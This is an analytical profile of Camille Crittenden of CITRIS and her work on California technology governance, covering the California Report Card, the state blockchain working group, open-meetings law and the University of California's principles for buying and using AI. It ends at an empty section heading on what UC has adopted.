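# Camille Crittenden on how California should govern AI and new technology

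## Crittenden's work at CITRIS and what she has written

Camille Crittenden is the executive director of CITRIS and the Banatao Institute, a research institute of the University of California (UC). CITRIS stands for the Center for Information Technology Research in the Interest of Society. Her reports, commentaries and public remarks cover how California should study, buy, use and regulate new technology, from blockchain (a shared record, kept on many computers, whose past entries are hard to alter unnoticed) to artificial intelligence. Many leading AI companies have their headquarters in California, and members of Congress have modelled bills on the state's laws. Crittenden has published little on AI law under her own name, and her colleagues at CITRIS wrote several pieces that a reader could easily mistake for hers.

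Crittenden came to technology policy from human rights work. Before joining CITRIS, she was executive director of the Human Rights Center at Berkeley Law, UC Berkeley's law school, and had earlier worked in fundraising and public relations at the San Francisco Opera and the University of California Press (CITRIS, 2012). At the Human Rights Center she helped develop a programme on human rights, technology and new media. In May 2012 she took charge of CITRIS's Data and Democracy Initiative, which built online tools for citizens who wanted to take part in politics. She kept that job when CITRIS made her its deputy director, and by August 2019 she was executive director.

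She also co-founded the CITRIS Policy Lab, now called CITRIS Tech Policy, with Brandie Nonnecke, a communications scholar who became its first director in late 2018. Her official CITRIS biography, *Camille Crittenden*, adds that she chaired the California Blockchain Working Group in 2019–20 and co-chaired a subcommittee of a UC working group on AI. She still sits on the UC group's successor, the UC AI Council, whose task is to put the university's principles for responsible AI into practice.

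### Why a university institute advises the state

Governor Gray Davis established CITRIS in 2000 as one of four California Institutes for Science and Innovation, as Saklawi reported in *Senate Bill 607 aims to authorize AI as research concentration* (2026), an article in UCLA's student newspaper, the Daily Bruin. The law behind the institutes authorises the University of California's governing board to place them on separate campuses, according to the California Senate Committee on Education's summary in *University of California Institutes for Science and Innovation* (2026). CITRIS has its headquarters at Berkeley and also draws on researchers at Davis, Merced and Santa Cruz.

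Advising the state grew out of that origin. Legislators have to write rules for technologies they don't build or study, and a public university can lend them people who do. According to a university profile of Nonnecke by Karen Vo, the Policy Lab recruits experts from the four campuses to help draft bills and brief the state legislature and Congress.

CITRIS's mission, though, gives it reasons to want technology to spread as well as to want it governed. Interviewed by Korte (2014) in *5 Q's for CITRIS Deputy Director Camille Crittenden*, Crittenden described that mission as connecting universities with industry and spurring new enterprise, alongside benefiting students, the state's economy and its citizens. CITRIS also has old ties to the present governor, as its *Advisory Board Members* lists Gavin Newsom among past members.

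The advice feeds into state policymaking. A bill, or proposed law, must pass both houses of the legislature, the Assembly and the Senate, before it reaches the governor. Legislators can replace a bill's entire content during this process. Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill (SB) 607 in September 2025 as a $23 billion research bond, then rewrote it in January 2026 to name AI as a permitted field of research for the four institutes. The Senate passed that version unanimously. The bill has since become a measure on funding for earthquake safety at the Golden Gate Bridge, according to the news organisation CalMatters's bill tracker.

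The governor can sign or veto a bill. The legislature can override a veto by a two-thirds vote in each house, but rarely does. The governor can also act without the legislature by issuing an executive order, a written instruction to state agencies. Newsom issued one on generative AI in 2023. Either branch can ask an advisory working group, a panel of outside experts, for a nonbinding report.

One recent episode followed most of these steps. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Wiener's bill to impose safety duties on developers of the largest AI models, and turned to a working group instead. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley led the group, according to a California State Senate press release. In their final report of June 2025, they recommended a "trust, but verify" approach but did not endorse any particular bill.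 That September Newsom signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, which requires large developers to write and publish safety protocols.

Many other bills concern automated decision systems, software that makes or helps make decisions about people, such as who gets a benefit, a job or parole. In *California's Legislative Push for Tech Regulation* (2025), the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body, called them a major theme of the 2025 session. California law treats such a system as high-risk if it assists or replaces human judgement in decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. In a December 2019 commentary that the CITRIS Policy Lab lists on its blog, Ginny Fahs, Nonnecke and Neal Parikh wrote that New York City's task force on these systems quickly fell apart because officials could not define which tools it should examine.

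### The California Report Card

Crittenden's work with state government began well before AI became its main subject. In January 2014 she, Nonnecke and the Berkeley engineering professor Ken Goldberg launched the California Report Card with the office of Newsom, then lieutenant governor. Residents could use the website, designed mainly for phones, to grade the state's performance. CITRIS's launch statement, *How do you grade California?*, credited the World Bank with part of the method and linked the project to Newsom's 2013 book on technology in government, *Citizenville*.

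Visitors to the site first graded the state from A+ to F on six issues, which Government Technology's *California Report Card Already Leads to Action* listed as the rollout of the Affordable Care Act, the quality of public schools, the cost of state colleges, services for undocumented immigrants, marijuana law and same-sex marriage. After they graded an issue, the site showed them the median grade. They could then enter an online "café", suggest an issue for the state to address, and grade other people's suggestions in the same way. Statistical models combined those grades to bring the most valued ideas to the top. Nonnecke later told Vo that the team had unknowingly been building a recommender system, the kind of software that large platforms use to choose what people see.

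Newsom and Goldberg made the case for the project in a 2014 newspaper op-ed, *Let's amplify California's collective intelligence*, which Crittenden did not sign. They wrote that elections, polls and focus groups are costly and infrequent, while extreme views easily dominate e-mail and social media. They had a "hunch" that engineering methods could find insights among the public's suggestions and resist manipulation by special interests.

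Crittenden told Korte that by late June 2014, more than 9,000 residents from all 58 counties had given over 23,000 grades and made over 300 suggestions. That is about two and a half grades per person on a card with six subjects, so many visitors must have stopped partway. The grades cannot substitute for an opinion poll, because the participants chose to take part and were a tiny fraction of the state's roughly 38 million people. The team knew that some groups would be hard to reach. The GovLab's *The California Report Card* mentions workshops to train local leaders in engaging low-income and rural residents and people with disabilities.

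The café had a better claim to success because it could raise issues that nobody had thought to ask about. Disaster preparedness was not among the six issues, yet it rose to the top of the suggestions. "Frankly, I didn't see that coming at all," Newsom told Government Technology, and in March 2014 he declared it a top priority. He responded quickly, but California's lieutenant governor has little executive power, and the agenda he announced was for himself and his staff. Crittenden mentioned no resulting law or spending in her account to Korte.

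She also helped assess the platform that same year. *Comparing Three Online Civic Engagement Platforms using the Spectrum of Public Participation* (Nelimarkka, Nonnecke and colleagues, 2014) compares the Report Card with the Living Voters Guide and Open Town Hall. The researchers scored each user interface on a ten-point scale for how well it supported five levels of participation, from informing people to consulting, involving, collaborating with and empowering them. The scores measure design, not whether officials acted on what people told them. Several of the assessors had helped build one of the three platforms.

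The team then adapted the method abroad. A version in Mexico drew 3,054 participants before the 2015 midterm elections, and one in the Philippines gathered 907 suggestions on preparing for floods and typhoons, according to CITRIS Policy Lab's *Reports & Publications*. In California the project lapsed, and the Civic Tech Field Guide's *California Report Card* (2021) lists it as "put to rest". Newsom returned to online consultation as governor in February 2025, when he announced Engaged California, a separate state platform that first took suggestions on recovery from the Los Angeles fires. The Office of Governor Newsom's *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (2026) describes the platform's extension to AI policy. Engaged California participants are asked to discuss an issue and look for common ground, whereas the Report Card collected grades from individuals.

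### Who wrote what

Two lists show who wrote most of the work. The Policy Lab's blog gives names and dates for commentary from 2017 to June 2022, and a list of reports from CITRIS continues to November 2025. The table includes Crittenden's main entries from both lists, work by groups she led or joined, and her recent public remarks.

| Date | Work | Authorship |
|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | *IoT & Sustainability*, a report on connected devices in cities | Nonnecke, M. Bruch, Crittenden |
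| July 2017 | *Inclusive AI*, a report | Nonnecke, T. Prabhakar, C. Brown, Crittenden |
| June 2019 | *Women's Reproductive Rights*, a study of Twitter bots | Nonnecke, A. Martin del Campo, S. Singh, W. Wu, Crittenden |
| Autumn 2019 | *The Kids Are Online—and Alright*, on teenagers and technology | Crittenden alone |
| July 2020 | Blockchain report to the legislature | State working group of 20, with Crittenden as chair |
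| July 2020 | *Blockchain For the Public Good*, commentary | Crittenden alone |
| October 2020 | *Blockchain, Digital Identity, and Health Records*, a report | M. Sistla, Crittenden |
| July 2021 | *California: Keep Public Meetings Open Through Technology*, commentary | Crittenden alone |
| October 2021 | *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, advice to UC | UC working group of 32; Crittenden co-chaired a subcommittee |
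| June 2022 | Op-ed on UC and the digital divide | Nonnecke, Crittenden |
| July 2025 | Panel on AI in Sacramento | Spoken remarks |
| November 2025 | *The Industry 5.0 Index*, a comparison of 92 countries | B. Handjiski, R. Martinovic, Crittenden |
| February 2026 | Comments on SB 607 | Interview with the Daily Bruin |

None of the commentaries she signed alone is about AI. The one most directly about state law is a July 2021 piece on the Bagley-Keene Act, the 1967 statute that requires state boards and commissions to meet in public. She noted that the act allowed members to join by teleconference only if every location, even a member's home, was open to the public. She also wrote two lighter pieces in 2021, one on diversity in aviation and one on the computing pioneer Ada Lovelace.

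The co-authored reports are weaker evidence of her own views. Her name comes last on every one in the table, and the order of names does not show who argued for which recommendation. The two working groups are weaker evidence still, because a chair has to sign what the members can agree on.

Two essays from 2019 call on California to lead in AI policy, and Crittenden wrote neither. Nonnecke and Jessica Cussins Newman, a researcher at Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, published *Fair, Reliable, and Safe* that May. The World Economic Forum published their second essay in October, and it circulates under two titles. The Policy Lab's blog calls it *How the 'California effect' could shape a global approach to ethical AI*, but the Forum's page, with the same opening and bylines, is Nonnecke and Cussins Newman (2019), *Here's how California is approaching the ethics of AI*. Other texts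 carry only the Policy Lab's name, including an April 2019 post on bills about government use of AI and the lab's advice on the 2023 executive order. Nothing in the lists ties either to Crittenden personally.

Crittenden and Nonnecke's joint op-ed of June 2022 is about broadband. No joint op-ed on AI has been found, and neither list contains one by Crittenden alone. The lists may be incomplete. For instance, the trade publication Government Technology has an author page for her, *Camille Crittenden*.

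The fullest source for her recent views on AI is Capitol Weekly's *California and AI* (2025), a transcript of a panel in Sacramento on 8 July 2025. Asked what people misunderstand about technology and democracy, she said that manipulated images get the headlines while algorithms in the background shape decisions in policing, health care, housing and employment. These are automated decision systems, though she did not use the term. She warned against just telling voters to do their own research, and cited a study, which she thought came from New York University, in which chatbots gave differing answers to basic questions about how and where to vote. She was fairly optimistic about the gap between what engineers build and what society needs. Engineers, she said, like solving problems and will take up an ethical problem if someone makes it part of the task.

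Crittenden called for policymakers, civil society and universities to collaborate more closely to address laws that lag behind technology. Jonathan Mehta Stein, who directs the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, agreed about the process but went further, comparing AI to cars, for which the public accepts speed limits, compulsory seatbelts and a federal safety agency. In her answers to the moderator, Crittenden did not propose such an agency or back any particular bill.

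She did comment on a bill in February 2026, when the Daily Bruin asked her about the version of SB 607 that concerned AI research. She said it continued Wiener's interest in promoting AI's benefits and in "trying to put guardrails around its use". The point about guardrails fits SB 53 much better, because SB 607 would have named AI as a permitted research field, and its summary contains no limit on anyone's use of the technology. She was more accurate in saying that the institutes already did a great deal of AI research and that the amendment would "highlight the work that we are already doing". She was speaking as the head of one of the four institutes the bill concerned.

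## The California Blockchain Working Group and its lessons

Crittenden's most substantial work for the state was on blockchain. From August 2019 to July 2020 she chaired the California Blockchain Working Group, created by Assembly Bill (AB) 2658, a 2018 law by Assemblymember Ian Calderon. Interest in the technology was then near its height, and companies were promoting it for uses as varied as land titles and elections. AB 2658 gave the group until 1 July 2020 to evaluate the uses, risks, benefits and legal implications of blockchain for state government and California businesses. The group also had to improve on a provisional legal definition of blockchain and recommend changes to other statutes.

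### Who served and how they wrote the report

AB 2658 reserved three places on the working group for the technology industry, three for other industries, three for people with a legal background, two each for privacy and consumer organisations, five for state officials and two for legislators. The state's Government Operations Agency invited nominations, including self-nominations, and took advice from the governor's office. The agency's secretary, Marybel Batjer, named Crittenden chair, Kang reported in *CITRIS E.D. Camille Crittenden named Chair of California Blockchain Working Group*.

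*Blockchain in California: A Roadmap*, the final report of the California Blockchain Working Group (2020), gives the group's membership as 21, while Crittenden speaks of 20. The figures can both be right, because the law provided for 20 members plus a chair, and one consumer representative, Kai Stinchcombe, withdrew before the group finished. Stinchcombe had published criticism of blockchain. The remaining consumer representative, Radhika Iyengar-Emens, had co-written a book on blockchain for business, and the group adapted much of its chapter on digital identity from that book. One of the legal members worked for Ripple, a blockchain payments company that also supported the report's design. People with a professional interest in the technology therefore held several seats, although the report contains many sceptical passages.

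A facilitator from California State University, Sacramento, interviewed every member for an hour to collect topics. The full group then met seven times, and subcommittees discussed finance and regulation. Benedetto Neitz (2020) writes in *Blockchain in California* that each member wrote or co-wrote some sections of the group's report and reviewed the rest. She is a law professor at Golden Gate University and wrote the sections on ethics, voting and the State Archives. Members of the public sent more than 150 comments. In ten responses to an online survey, people warned against a "technology in search of a problem" or doubted that the state should use blockchain.

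### A definition and a test

AB 2658 provisionally defined blockchain as "a mathematically secured, chronological, and decentralized ledger or database". The mathematics relies on hash functions, which turn any data into a short string of fixed length. Changing one letter of the data changes the string completely. Each new block of entries includes the hash of the block before it, so anyone who alters an old entry breaks the chain from that point on, and other computers with copies can detect the break.

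The group preferred to define blockchain by its purpose, calling it a "domain of technology" for building decentralised systems that make shared data easier to verify among participants who may have no prior reason to trust each other. Such a system must include at least one distributed ledger, a store of data in which users can verify the order of transactions mathematically. It may also include "smart contracts", programs in the ledger that automatically carry out steps the parties have agreed in advance. The group kept the definition broad to leave room for different designs. Two experts who reviewed a later paper, Sistla and Crittenden's *Blockchain, Digital Identity, and Health Records* (2020), thought the definition was too broad because, by their reading, it would cover GitHub, a site where programmers keep code together with its history, and parts of Amazon's cloud service.

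The members acknowledged that a blockchain can't verify that the information people enter is true. If someone records that the temperature in Sacramento on 14 March was 102 degrees, the ledger can show who made the entry, when, and whether they later withdrew it, but not whether the temperature was correct. The members also conceded that an ordinary central database is usually faster, cheaper and easier to update. In their view, the only reason to choose blockchain is to avoid relying on one person or organisation to maintain the record honestly.

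To help agencies decide whether they have such a reason, the group adapted a set of questions from a 2018 World Economic Forum paper, one of whose authors, Sheila Warren, was a member. In simplified form they are:

1. Can a digital record represent the asset?
2. Is a permanent record possible and desirable, and do the responsible parties agree on how to manage it?
3. Would the record include private information? If so, that information should stay off the blockchain.
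4. Do regulators need to take part?
5. Would it help to remove an intermediary?
6. Do several parties need to write to the record as well as read it?
7. Do the parties need more trust in each other or in the system?

The working group meant these questions as a quick first screen for senior officials, who would still have to compare costs and benefits. A shopping list, for example, fails the second question because nobody needs a permanent one.

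### Three pilots and the proposed changes to the law

The group recommended three pilots. The Department of Food and Agriculture could trace contaminated food by combining data from growers, transporters, wholesalers and retailers. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had identified three possible projects: a digital wallet for identification, a shared record of each vehicle's life, and a more secure way to exchange driver records with other states. The DMV had put these projects on hold to deal with the pandemic. The State Archives could use blockchain to put their holdings online.

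Food tracing fits the test well because many competing companies would have to add to the same record. The archives fit it badly because only the State Archives Division would write to the ledger. The group concedes in its own chapter that blockchain "may not be required to digitize the archives". It quotes an e-mail from David Jefferson, a specialist in election security, who argued that blockchains are mainly useful where several writers distrust one another. Archivists could instead sign each digital document cryptographically and distribute many copies. The introductory letter nonetheless lists better access and more storage as benefits of a blockchain platform, though digitising paper by any method would bring them. The group chose the archives largely because a failure there would harm few people. The pilot is therefore safe, but it is unlikely to show whether the state needs blockchain.

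The group was less thorough on changes to other laws, and said it would not set out comprehensive steps. It asked the legislature to adopt its definition and to use technology-neutral wording in statutes. It also proposed letting public bodies issue identity documents as verifiable credentials. These are digitally signed documents that a person can keep on a phone, while the blockchain holds only what a recipient needs to check them. For birth, death and marriage records, the group suggested amending three sections of the Health and Safety Code. It saw no need to amend the state's privacy laws.

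Other proposals would have favoured the industry more directly. The group suggested an "innovation zone" with incentives and legal protection for blockchain companies, and further study of whether to exempt some digital tokens from state securities law. The chapter on cybersecurity was more cautious. According to Techwire's *State Blockchain Report Examines Potential Pilots, Uses for the Technology*, it proposed an experimental period of perhaps five to seven years when official records would go only on private or permissioned blockchains, where an operator controls access or decides who may add records. This would reduce the risk but bring back the central authority that blockchain is supposed to make unnecessary.

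### "Things, not people"

In *Blockchain for the public good*, a July 2020 CITRIS commentary, Crittenden wrote that the state should first refine blockchain on "things, not people", and take greater care with services for people in precarious circumstances, such as those without homes or jobs. After a year as chair, she still wondered whether the technology would rival the internet or turn out to be "a significant but passing fad".

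Car registration shows how the first kind of use might work. The manufacturer records the make, model and price when it transfers a new car to a dealer. The dealer sells the car and shares the buyer's details with the DMV, which checks the vehicle's history and confirms the registration. A smart contract then assigns a licence plate and creates the title. Later owners, insurers and dismantlers work from the same history, so it's harder to hide a crash or sell a car illegally. If someone enters a false mileage or the wrong owner, the mistake stays in the permanent record, which the group listed among the problems to solve. But the owner still has the car, and the DMV can run its old system alongside the new one until it has fixed the fault.

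A homeless person applying for supportive housing in Alameda County needs a photo ID, a Social Security card and proof of disability, housing history and homelessness, and may have to visit four government offices to collect them. With a blockchain wallet, agencies could verify the documents once and the applicant could send them electronically. But the applicant would need a card, phone, password or fingerprint to open the wallet. Someone who lost the card would have to visit an office to replace it, which is the kind of trip the wallet was meant to save, and might go without housing or medical care during the delay.

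Crittenden's distinction is useful, but some cases don't fit it. She thought birth, death and marriage certificates suitable for early use, though these are records about people. The DMV's digital wallet is also about people, and the group named driver's licences and health records as near-term opportunities for digital identity. The car differs from the housing application in how much a person loses when the system fails, and whether they have another way to get what they need. The group applied a similar standard to welfare when it advised keeping any pilot small, after state experts had warned it against trying one at all.

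### Digital identity for homeless Californians

Three months later Crittenden examined the harder kind of case with Maitreyi Sistla, an assistant at the CITRIS Policy Lab who had also supported the working group. They asked how blockchain-based identity and health records might affect homeless people in California. They reported sixteen interviews, but their breakdown by type adds up to fifteen. Of those fifteen, most were with academics, companies, charities and government staff, one was with a caseworker, and none was with a homeless person.

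They also used a survey of state chief information officers, most of whom said their staff knew little about blockchain. The working group had commissioned the survey for its own report, where the group described the respondents more loosely as state employees in information technology. Only 23 replied, and the group warned that they might not be representative. Seventeen of them named implementation, including expense and training, as a key concern.

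Sistla and Crittenden saw two main benefits. The first was faster applications for public assistance. Caseworkers in the San Francisco Bay Area estimated that about half of homeless people there lacked a government ID on a given day, and a survey by the city of Austin, Texas, found a similar share. The paper's summary presents the Bay Area estimate as a statewide figure. The second benefit was better medical care. California's 21 public hospital systems treat about 123,000 homeless patients a year, many of whom move between counties whose record systems aren't connected. Patients who controlled their own records could take them from one hospital to the next.

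The hard part was proving that the person opening a record was its owner. Homeless people who lose ID cards will also lose smart cards and forget passwords, so many of the companies had turned to fingerprints and other biometrics. Service providers doubted that their clients, who associate fingerprinting with the police, would agree to this. In Austin, 80% of the homeless people surveyed were unwilling to register biometrics for a digital ID or health record. Sistla and Crittenden suggested that the government would have to educate people about how the data is stored and used. That may clear up misunderstandings, but people can understand the system and still not trust the government with their data.

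Cost was another obstacle, because the state was already paying for systems meant to solve the same problem. One programme offered almost $50 million to get health providers to join information exchanges. Sistla and Crittenden describe a person who moves from Alameda County to San Francisco and loses their ID on the way. A caseworker can already find a scan of the ID in a shared homelessness database, ask a few questions and transfer the person's food benefits. Different data formats often make this harder, but blockchain alone wouldn't make the counties adopt a common one.

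Their third concern was security. They wrote that advances in quantum computing might let people reverse hash functions within 30 to 50 years and expose medical data. They based much of this on an interview with two Caltech researchers. It is probably not the most pressing danger, because known quantum methods threaten digital signatures far more than hashes, and ordinary computers can already recover some hashed data. For example, a Social Security number has nine digits, so an attacker can hash all billion possibilities and look for a match unless the designers add a secret value.

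An appendix records disagreements from the expert reviewers, one of whom argued that a conventional database could improve health records just as much. Austin's MyPass project supports that doubt. It used blockchain only to notarise uploaded documents, and its team saw very few uses for the technology in the public sector. Sistla and Crittenden, whose funders included Ripple, still thought that blockchain could improve services. But they concluded that homeless people would not benefit until someone solved the login problem, and they asked what a government-run blockchain would offer that a database would not. Their evidence gives no strong reason to think it would offer much.

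### What the state did with the report

Crittenden told Techwire in July 2020 that she did not know whether the legislature would hold a hearing on the report. The following February, Senator Robert Hertzberg, who had served on the group, introduced *Senate Bill No. 689* (2021) to revise the legal definition of blockchain, which was one of the group's main requests. A single legislator can introduce a bill, so this one is little evidence of what the legislature as a whole thought of the report.

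Hertzberg had more success with SB 786, which Newsom signed in 2022. It allows county recorders to issue certified birth, death and marriage records using blockchain. The group had recommended something similar, but the idea was older than the group. Its chapter on vital records cites SB 373, a February 2019 bill on the same subject.

The executive branch took up blockchain again in May 2022, when Newsom issued an executive order on it and on crypto assets. Four state bodies, including the Government Operations Agency, responded that December with *Towards Responsible Innovation* (California Business, Consumer Services and Housing Agency, 2022). Its chapter on public uses is about two pages long, out of roughly 25, and most of the rest covers consultation and regulation.

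The work on vehicle records went furthest. In July 2024 the DMV announced that it had put 42 million car titles on the Avalanche blockchain with the software company Oxhead Alpha, to make transfers easier and fraud easier to detect. This closely resembles one of the 2020 pilots and follows Crittenden's advice to start with things. But the DMV had brought the idea to the working group, so the resemblance is poor evidence that the report caused the project.

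### The open-meetings law

In July 2021, Crittenden argued in *Keep Public Meetings Open Through Technology* that the Bagley-Keene Act had made the working group's report needlessly hard to write. Before the pandemic, the act required public access to every location from which members took part, so they couldn't simply join a video call from home. They met three times in person, then finished the work online after Newsom suspended parts of the act in March 2020. Crittenden thought that remote meetings from the start would have let the state recruit members from more parts of California.

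Members could not write together in a shared document either. The act bars a majority of a state body from discussing its business outside a public meeting, and comments in a shared draft could count as such a discussion. A government employee therefore had to collect each member's text, combine the pieces and circulate the result, and repeat the process for every revision. Crittenden asked legislators to permit collaborative writing tools, whose settings can control who sees and edits a document. She suggested this could make drafting quicker and more open to the public. It would be more open only if the public could follow the edits, and she did not spell out a rule requiring that.

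On remote meetings, Crittenden relied on a June 2021 report by the Little Hoover Commission, an independent state watchdog that had surveyed dozens of boards and commissions. In CalMatters' *Make online meetings for public agencies a fixture in California*, commissioners Pedro Nava and Bill Emmerson wrote that more than 90% of those that replied said remote meetings had cut their costs, mostly by saving on travel. According to Crittenden, the commission also found better public access and no drop in the number of meetings. The evidence on cost is convincing, since boards had often flown members to Sacramento every month. The evidence on access is weaker because it came from the boards, which have their own reasons to like remote meetings.

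Nava and Emmerson wanted the state to guarantee the public a remote link to meetings and to make it easier for officials to attend remotely. Few people object to the public link, but remote attendance by officials is disputed, particularly because the commission wanted to allow fully remote meetings, as YubaNet reported. Press and open-government groups, including the First Amendment Coalition, argued that officials who appear only on a screen can avoid the people their decisions affect. Reporters and residents can't approach them in the corridor, and a protest outside an empty hearing room has little force. Crittenden's commentary discusses the security of online meetings but doesn't address this objection. The objection matters less for an unpaid advisory group like hers than for a board that sets rates or revokes licences.

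The legislature eventually compromised. In 2021 it passed AB 361, which extended the pandemic rules only until 31 January 2022, and further temporary measures followed. SB 544, by Senator John Laird, set longer-lasting rules in 2023. A member of a state board can generally take part from a private location if a majority of the board gathers at one place open to the public, with an exception for members with disabilities. The public must be able to attend both remotely and in person. These rules were due to expire at the start of 2026, but in 2025 SB 470 extended them until 1 January 2030. Neither law took up Crittenden's proposal on shared drafting.

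## How government should buy and use AI

At the Sacramento panel in July 2025, Crittenden said that fakes that make headlines deserve attention, but that algorithms working in the background perhaps deserve more. Her examples of fakes, in Capitol Weekly's transcript, were a picture of the Pope in a puffy coat and a video of Nancy Pelosi slowed down to make her seem drunk. Other people can expose a fake because it is public, but someone whom software has ranked low for housing may never learn that software played a part. Crittenden gave no figures for either kind of harm, so her remark is a reason to examine these algorithms more closely, not evidence that they do more damage.

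Her main example was predictive policing, in which software uses past crime records to suggest where officers should patrol. A bias in such a system can reinforce itself. Suppose two neighbourhoods have the same amount of crime, but police send 60 patrols to one and 40 to the other. If officers record crimes in proportion to the patrols, 60% of the recorded crime will come from the first neighbourhood. Software that assigns patrols in proportion to the records will keep the split at 60 to 40, and each year's records will seem to confirm it. Software that sends an even larger share of patrols to the neighbourhood with more recorded crime will widen the gap. The effect is strongest for offences that officers discover themselves, such as drug possession, and weaker for burglary, which victims often report wherever the patrols are.

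Crittenden had helped describe this problem eight years earlier in CITRIS's *Inclusive AI* (2017), a white paper for city governments by Nonnecke, Prabhakar and colleagues. Microsoft co-sponsored the paper, which includes a Microsoft scheduling product among its examples of useful technology. *Inclusive AI* found mixed evidence on predictive policing. Los Angeles and Atlanta reported less crime, but the research organisation RAND found no significant fall in property crime when it evaluated a programme in Shreveport, Louisiana. Several police departments in the San Francisco Bay Area had decided against the technology.

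### Early advice to cities

The CITRIS paper encouraged cities to use AI, and some of its examples carried little risk. Las Vegas searched about 16,000 tweets a day for signs of food poisoning and sent inspectors to those restaurants. The visits led to citations 15% of the time, compared with 9% for random inspections. If the software picked the wrong restaurant, an inspector lost some time. In Michigan, by contrast, the unemployment agency's MiDAS system wrongly found fraud in more than 20,000 claims. The state seized tax refunds and part of people's wages, and some of the accused went bankrupt.

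Much of the advice concerns choices that a city should make before it picks a tool. One is whether it would rather have more false alarms or more missed cases. A fire department with plenty of inspectors may accept many false alarms to avoid missing a dangerous building. A court that uses software to predict reoffending may prefer to miss some dangerous people rather than label harmless ones as high-risk. The supplier can adjust the software to reduce either kind of mistake, but the city has to decide which.

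Cities also have to say exactly what the software should predict. "Criminal activity" could mean assault, vandalism or both, and a "good employee" could be someone who sells a lot or someone who stays for years. Fairness is even harder to specify, because a system often cannot satisfy every definition at once. If a court detains equal shares of men and women, it may jail women who pose no danger just to match the figure for men. The paper instead proposes comparing people who are alike in legitimate respects, such as the number of past convictions. It describes this as making the software equally accurate for each group, but its example is detaining black and white defendants at equal rates. A contract that confused these two standards would be hard to enforce.

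Retraining the policing software on newer data would feed the bias back in, because that data comes from patrols the software itself has directed. The authors suggested retraining to keep software from repeating old patterns. Their other suggestion on data, to collect more of it where some groups are missing or overrepresented, is better suited to the problem.

They also wanted AI to advise officials and leave the final decision to a person. But their own examples include harmful systems that only gave advice. COMPAS, a commercial tool, scores defendants' risk of reoffending, but judges still make the decisions. A 2016 study found it was right about 60% of the time. It more often wrongly labelled black defendants high-risk and white defendants low-risk. A judge who cannot see how the software reached a score has little basis for correcting it.

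The most useful recommendation was for outside researchers to test the tools continually, especially when suppliers keep their algorithms secret. Such testing would also bring work to institutes like CITRIS, but the results from Shreveport show why a city shouldn't rely on a police department's or supplier's own account. The paper gives much less detail on how to secure researchers' access in a contract. That question came up again when Crittenden's own university examined the AI it was buying.

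### The University of California's working group

In August 2020 UC set up a Presidential Working Group on Artificial Intelligence, with 32 faculty and staff from all ten campuses and the president's office. Nonnecke led it with the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and UC's chief compliance officer, Alexander Bustamante. Nonnecke also led the writing of the final report, which the University of California (2021) published in October 2021. The report covers the use of AI in the university's services, such as hiring and health care, but not in academic research.

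The members proposed eight principles. The university should ask whether AI suits a task at all, tell people when it is using AI, and make sure that its tools work reliably and safely. It should also check them for bias, protect personal data, respect people's rights and dignity, spread the benefits fairly, and answer for the results. The members counted at least 170 such lists that organisations had already published, and most of this one is familiar. The first principle, appropriateness, has the most force because it can rule out a tool altogether. The policing subcommittee applied it strictly and concluded that campus police should not use social media data.

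Procurement became central because, as the group's survey of campus technology chiefs showed, UC bought most of its AI tools from outside suppliers. A buyer has the most power before it signs, when it can still demand information or walk away. The group made four main recommendations:

1. Build the principles into purchasing rules, and train purchasing staff to recognise the risks of AI.
2. Set up a council on each campus, with faculty, staff and students, to guide decisions.
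3. Assess how serious, widespread, lasting, reversible and likely any harm would be, and review a tool thoroughly if it poses more than a moderate risk to people's rights.
4. List those riskier tools in a public database, with their purpose, their limits and a way for people to contest a decision.

The members also noted that purchasing rules don't cover tools that staff start using without a formal purchase. They asked staff to report these tools to their campus council. The human resources subcommittee added a contract term that would require suppliers to review their AI periodically and adjust it to reduce bias.

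### Advice on tools for students

Crittenden and Liv Hassett, a lawyer for the Berkeley campus, co-chaired the subcommittee on student experience. Its seven members were more welcoming of AI than their colleagues who worked on policing. UC had just received 250,000 undergraduate applications, and the members thought the university should consider using AI in admissions if this saved time and offset human bias. They wanted a person to judge what a model couldn't measure, such as applicants' life experiences.

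One of the two failures they studied was GRADE, software that the computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin had used in admissions. It learned from past decisions how likely the admissions committee was to accept each new applicant. GRADE cut reviewing time by an estimated 74%, but critics objected that it could copy the committee's old preferences, including for applicants from prestigious universities, and the university stopped using it.

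The other failure was in England, where the exam regulator, Ofqual, replaced cancelled exams in 2020 with grades from an algorithm. It fitted each school's results to those of the previous three years, so a strong student at a weak school could be marked down. About 36% of students received a lower grade than their teachers had predicted. Students in small classes kept their teachers' grades, so the cuts affected state schools more, because their classes tend to be larger. Ofqual could not test the method properly because it had no teacher predictions from earlier years.

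The subcommittee's main rule, which follows from cases like these, is that UC should adopt a student tool only if it has enough information about the training data and about how the tool has performed in practice. The rule would have stopped Ofqual's algorithm. Applied literally, it would also exclude any new product, because a tool has no record until somebody uses it. A small trial in which a person also decides each case would be one way to avoid this.

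The case for chatbots that answer new students' questions was stronger. Georgia State University reported that its own chatbot, Pounce, reduced the number of students who accepted a place but never arrived by 22%. A controlled study in North Carolina found smaller benefits. Enrolment rose by three percentage points and acceptance of financial aid by eight. Such chatbots are also a much safer use of AI. Crittenden had proposed in 2020 that the state try blockchain on "things, not people". These chatbots do deal with people, but a mistaken reminder about a form does little damage.

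Mental health chatbots are riskier, and the members trusted the evidence for them too much. They cited research they described as "independent", in which students who chatted with a program called Tess had 28% fewer symptoms of depression. But Michiel Rauws, who co-wrote the study, founded the company that makes Tess. The members still proposed sensible safeguards. Students should consent, clinicians should help choose the tool, and the software must be able to pass a conversation to a human. It should not diagnose anyone or prescribe treatment.

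The subcommittee made its best argument about software that watches students through a webcam during exams. Some of these programs had failed to recognise students of colour, and others could treat a disabled student's unusual typing as a sign of cheating. UC lets students challenge an accusation of misconduct, but a student has no real way to answer one if neither they nor the instructor can understand why the software flagged them. Advocacy groups had called for a ban on remote proctoring. The subcommittee instead asked for careful vetting, notice to students and a right to contest the result.

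It was less demanding of UC itself. Several campuses already used statistical models in admissions, kept the formulas secret and gave rejected applicants no individual explanation. The members thought UC could be more open, but worried that consultants would help applicants exploit a published formula. They also blamed sensational news articles for some of the public's fear of algorithms. Four years later, Crittenden complained instead that headlines distracted people from algorithms of this kind.

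### What UC has adopted

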